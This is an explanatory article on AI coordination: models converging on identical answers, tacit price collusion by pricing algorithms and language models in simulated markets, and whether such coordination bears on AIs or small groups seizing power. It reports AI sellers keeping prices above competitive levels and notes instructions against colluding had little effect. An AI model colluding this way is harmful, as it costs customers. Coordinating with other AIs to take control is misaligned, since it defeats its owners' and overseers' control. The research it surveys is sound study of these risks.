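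Counting identical answers avoids the argument over how to measure similarity. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models from more than 20 developers. When the models had to name a tree, 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When they could pick any word in English, 46 percent were "serendipity". When they had to name a condiment, they usually chose "ketchup", and 91 percent of the other answers were "mustard".

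Agreement between AIs on trivial choices takes no power from anyone, but two systems that tend to make the same choice can coordinate without exchanging a message. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer 36 percent of the time when they just had to pick one, and 52 percent when they were trying to match. People trying to match did so 31 percent of the time. When the aim was to give different answers, nearly all pairs of models agreed less often, so the models were not just repeating a habit. Even then, the pairs that were most alike to begin with tended to match more often.

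### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have studied coordination between AIs mostly in simulated markets, where programs can keep prices high without making an agreement. In the four-seller market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each seller makes 0.20 per round if all four charge the monopoly price, which earns them the most as a group. A seller that undercuts the others makes 0.34 that round. But if the others retaliate by cutting their prices to the competitive level, each seller makes 0.08. Two such rounds cost the undercutter more than it gained, so a seller earns more by keeping its price high if the others would retaliate for that long.

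Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple pricing programs consistently learned by trial and error, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When one program undercut the others, they punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

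In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4, which needs no such training. Two copies set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, the researchers gave each copy the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. They told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or reveal that its competitor was also an AI.

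The competitive price in this market was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. When the instructions said that undercutting usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69. When they stressed profit instead, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits came close to the maximum. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced GPT-4's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially. The average price stayed at 1.69 even when they told the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which should have made it more likely to undercut.

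In February 2026 Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the instructions that had produced the highest prices. It charged 1.79 on average, about 22 percent above the competitive price. Each firm earned 27.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. GPT-4 had gained more by keeping prices high.

Collusion also broke down in some markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of DeepSeek-R1 acted as sellers. Two sellers settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level and three on prices 36 percent above it, but four reached only 11 percent and five only 3 percent. Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. The increase fell to 10 percent when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about past prices. However, prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive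 level when the sellers differed in model size, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Lee tested whether it matters that the models come from different developers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each combination 20 times. The table shows how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion the sellers captured on average. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

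| Sellers | Share of extra profit captured | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 5 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 5 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 3 |

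The last row is the most encouraging for anyone who relies on a variety of developers, since half of those runs ended near competitive profits. But Gemini and Claude together kept more of the extra profit than either did alone, so adding a second developer made the outcome worse. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, in which pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In that experiment, outside enforcement had an effect, but telling the models not to collude did not.

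Lee's figures are tentative because none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets passes the main statistical test after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, and because the models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The models also don't appear to have been skilled at colluding. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and in four of its 20 runs against itself the price stayed there. That was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. High prices in these markets seem to have come more from where the models set their first prices and where they stopped changing them than from any threat of retaliation.

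None of these experiments shows that AIs from rival developers would cooperate to take control. The pricing programs served their owners at customers' expense. AIs that agreed to seize power together would be acting against their owners, and they would have to agree on much more than a single number they can all see. Equally, models that fail to collude over prices might still cooperate when they had far more to gain.

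The pricing results are more relevant to control by a small group of people. A few companies that let AI run their businesses could act in their common interest without their executives meeting. Competition law would be hard to use against them, because it generally requires an agreement.

### People playing companies and states

Whether rivals restrain each other also depends on the people in charge, and researchers have explored those people's choices with strategy games. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the consequences.

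*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games, mainly through structured questioning of the three senior facilitators. International agreements and the difficulty of making them last were recurring themes, and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often players centralised AI development, cooperated or fought.

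Exact counts would not be much better evidence, because the outcome partly reflects what the designers and facilitators already believed. The designers decide which moves exist, and the facilitators decide whether a cyberattack or an attempt to seize power succeeds. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gives the designers a reason to include crises. Players may also take risks that a real president would not, because nobody dies if they start a war. Or they may cooperate more easily, because they have no voters or shareholders to answer to.
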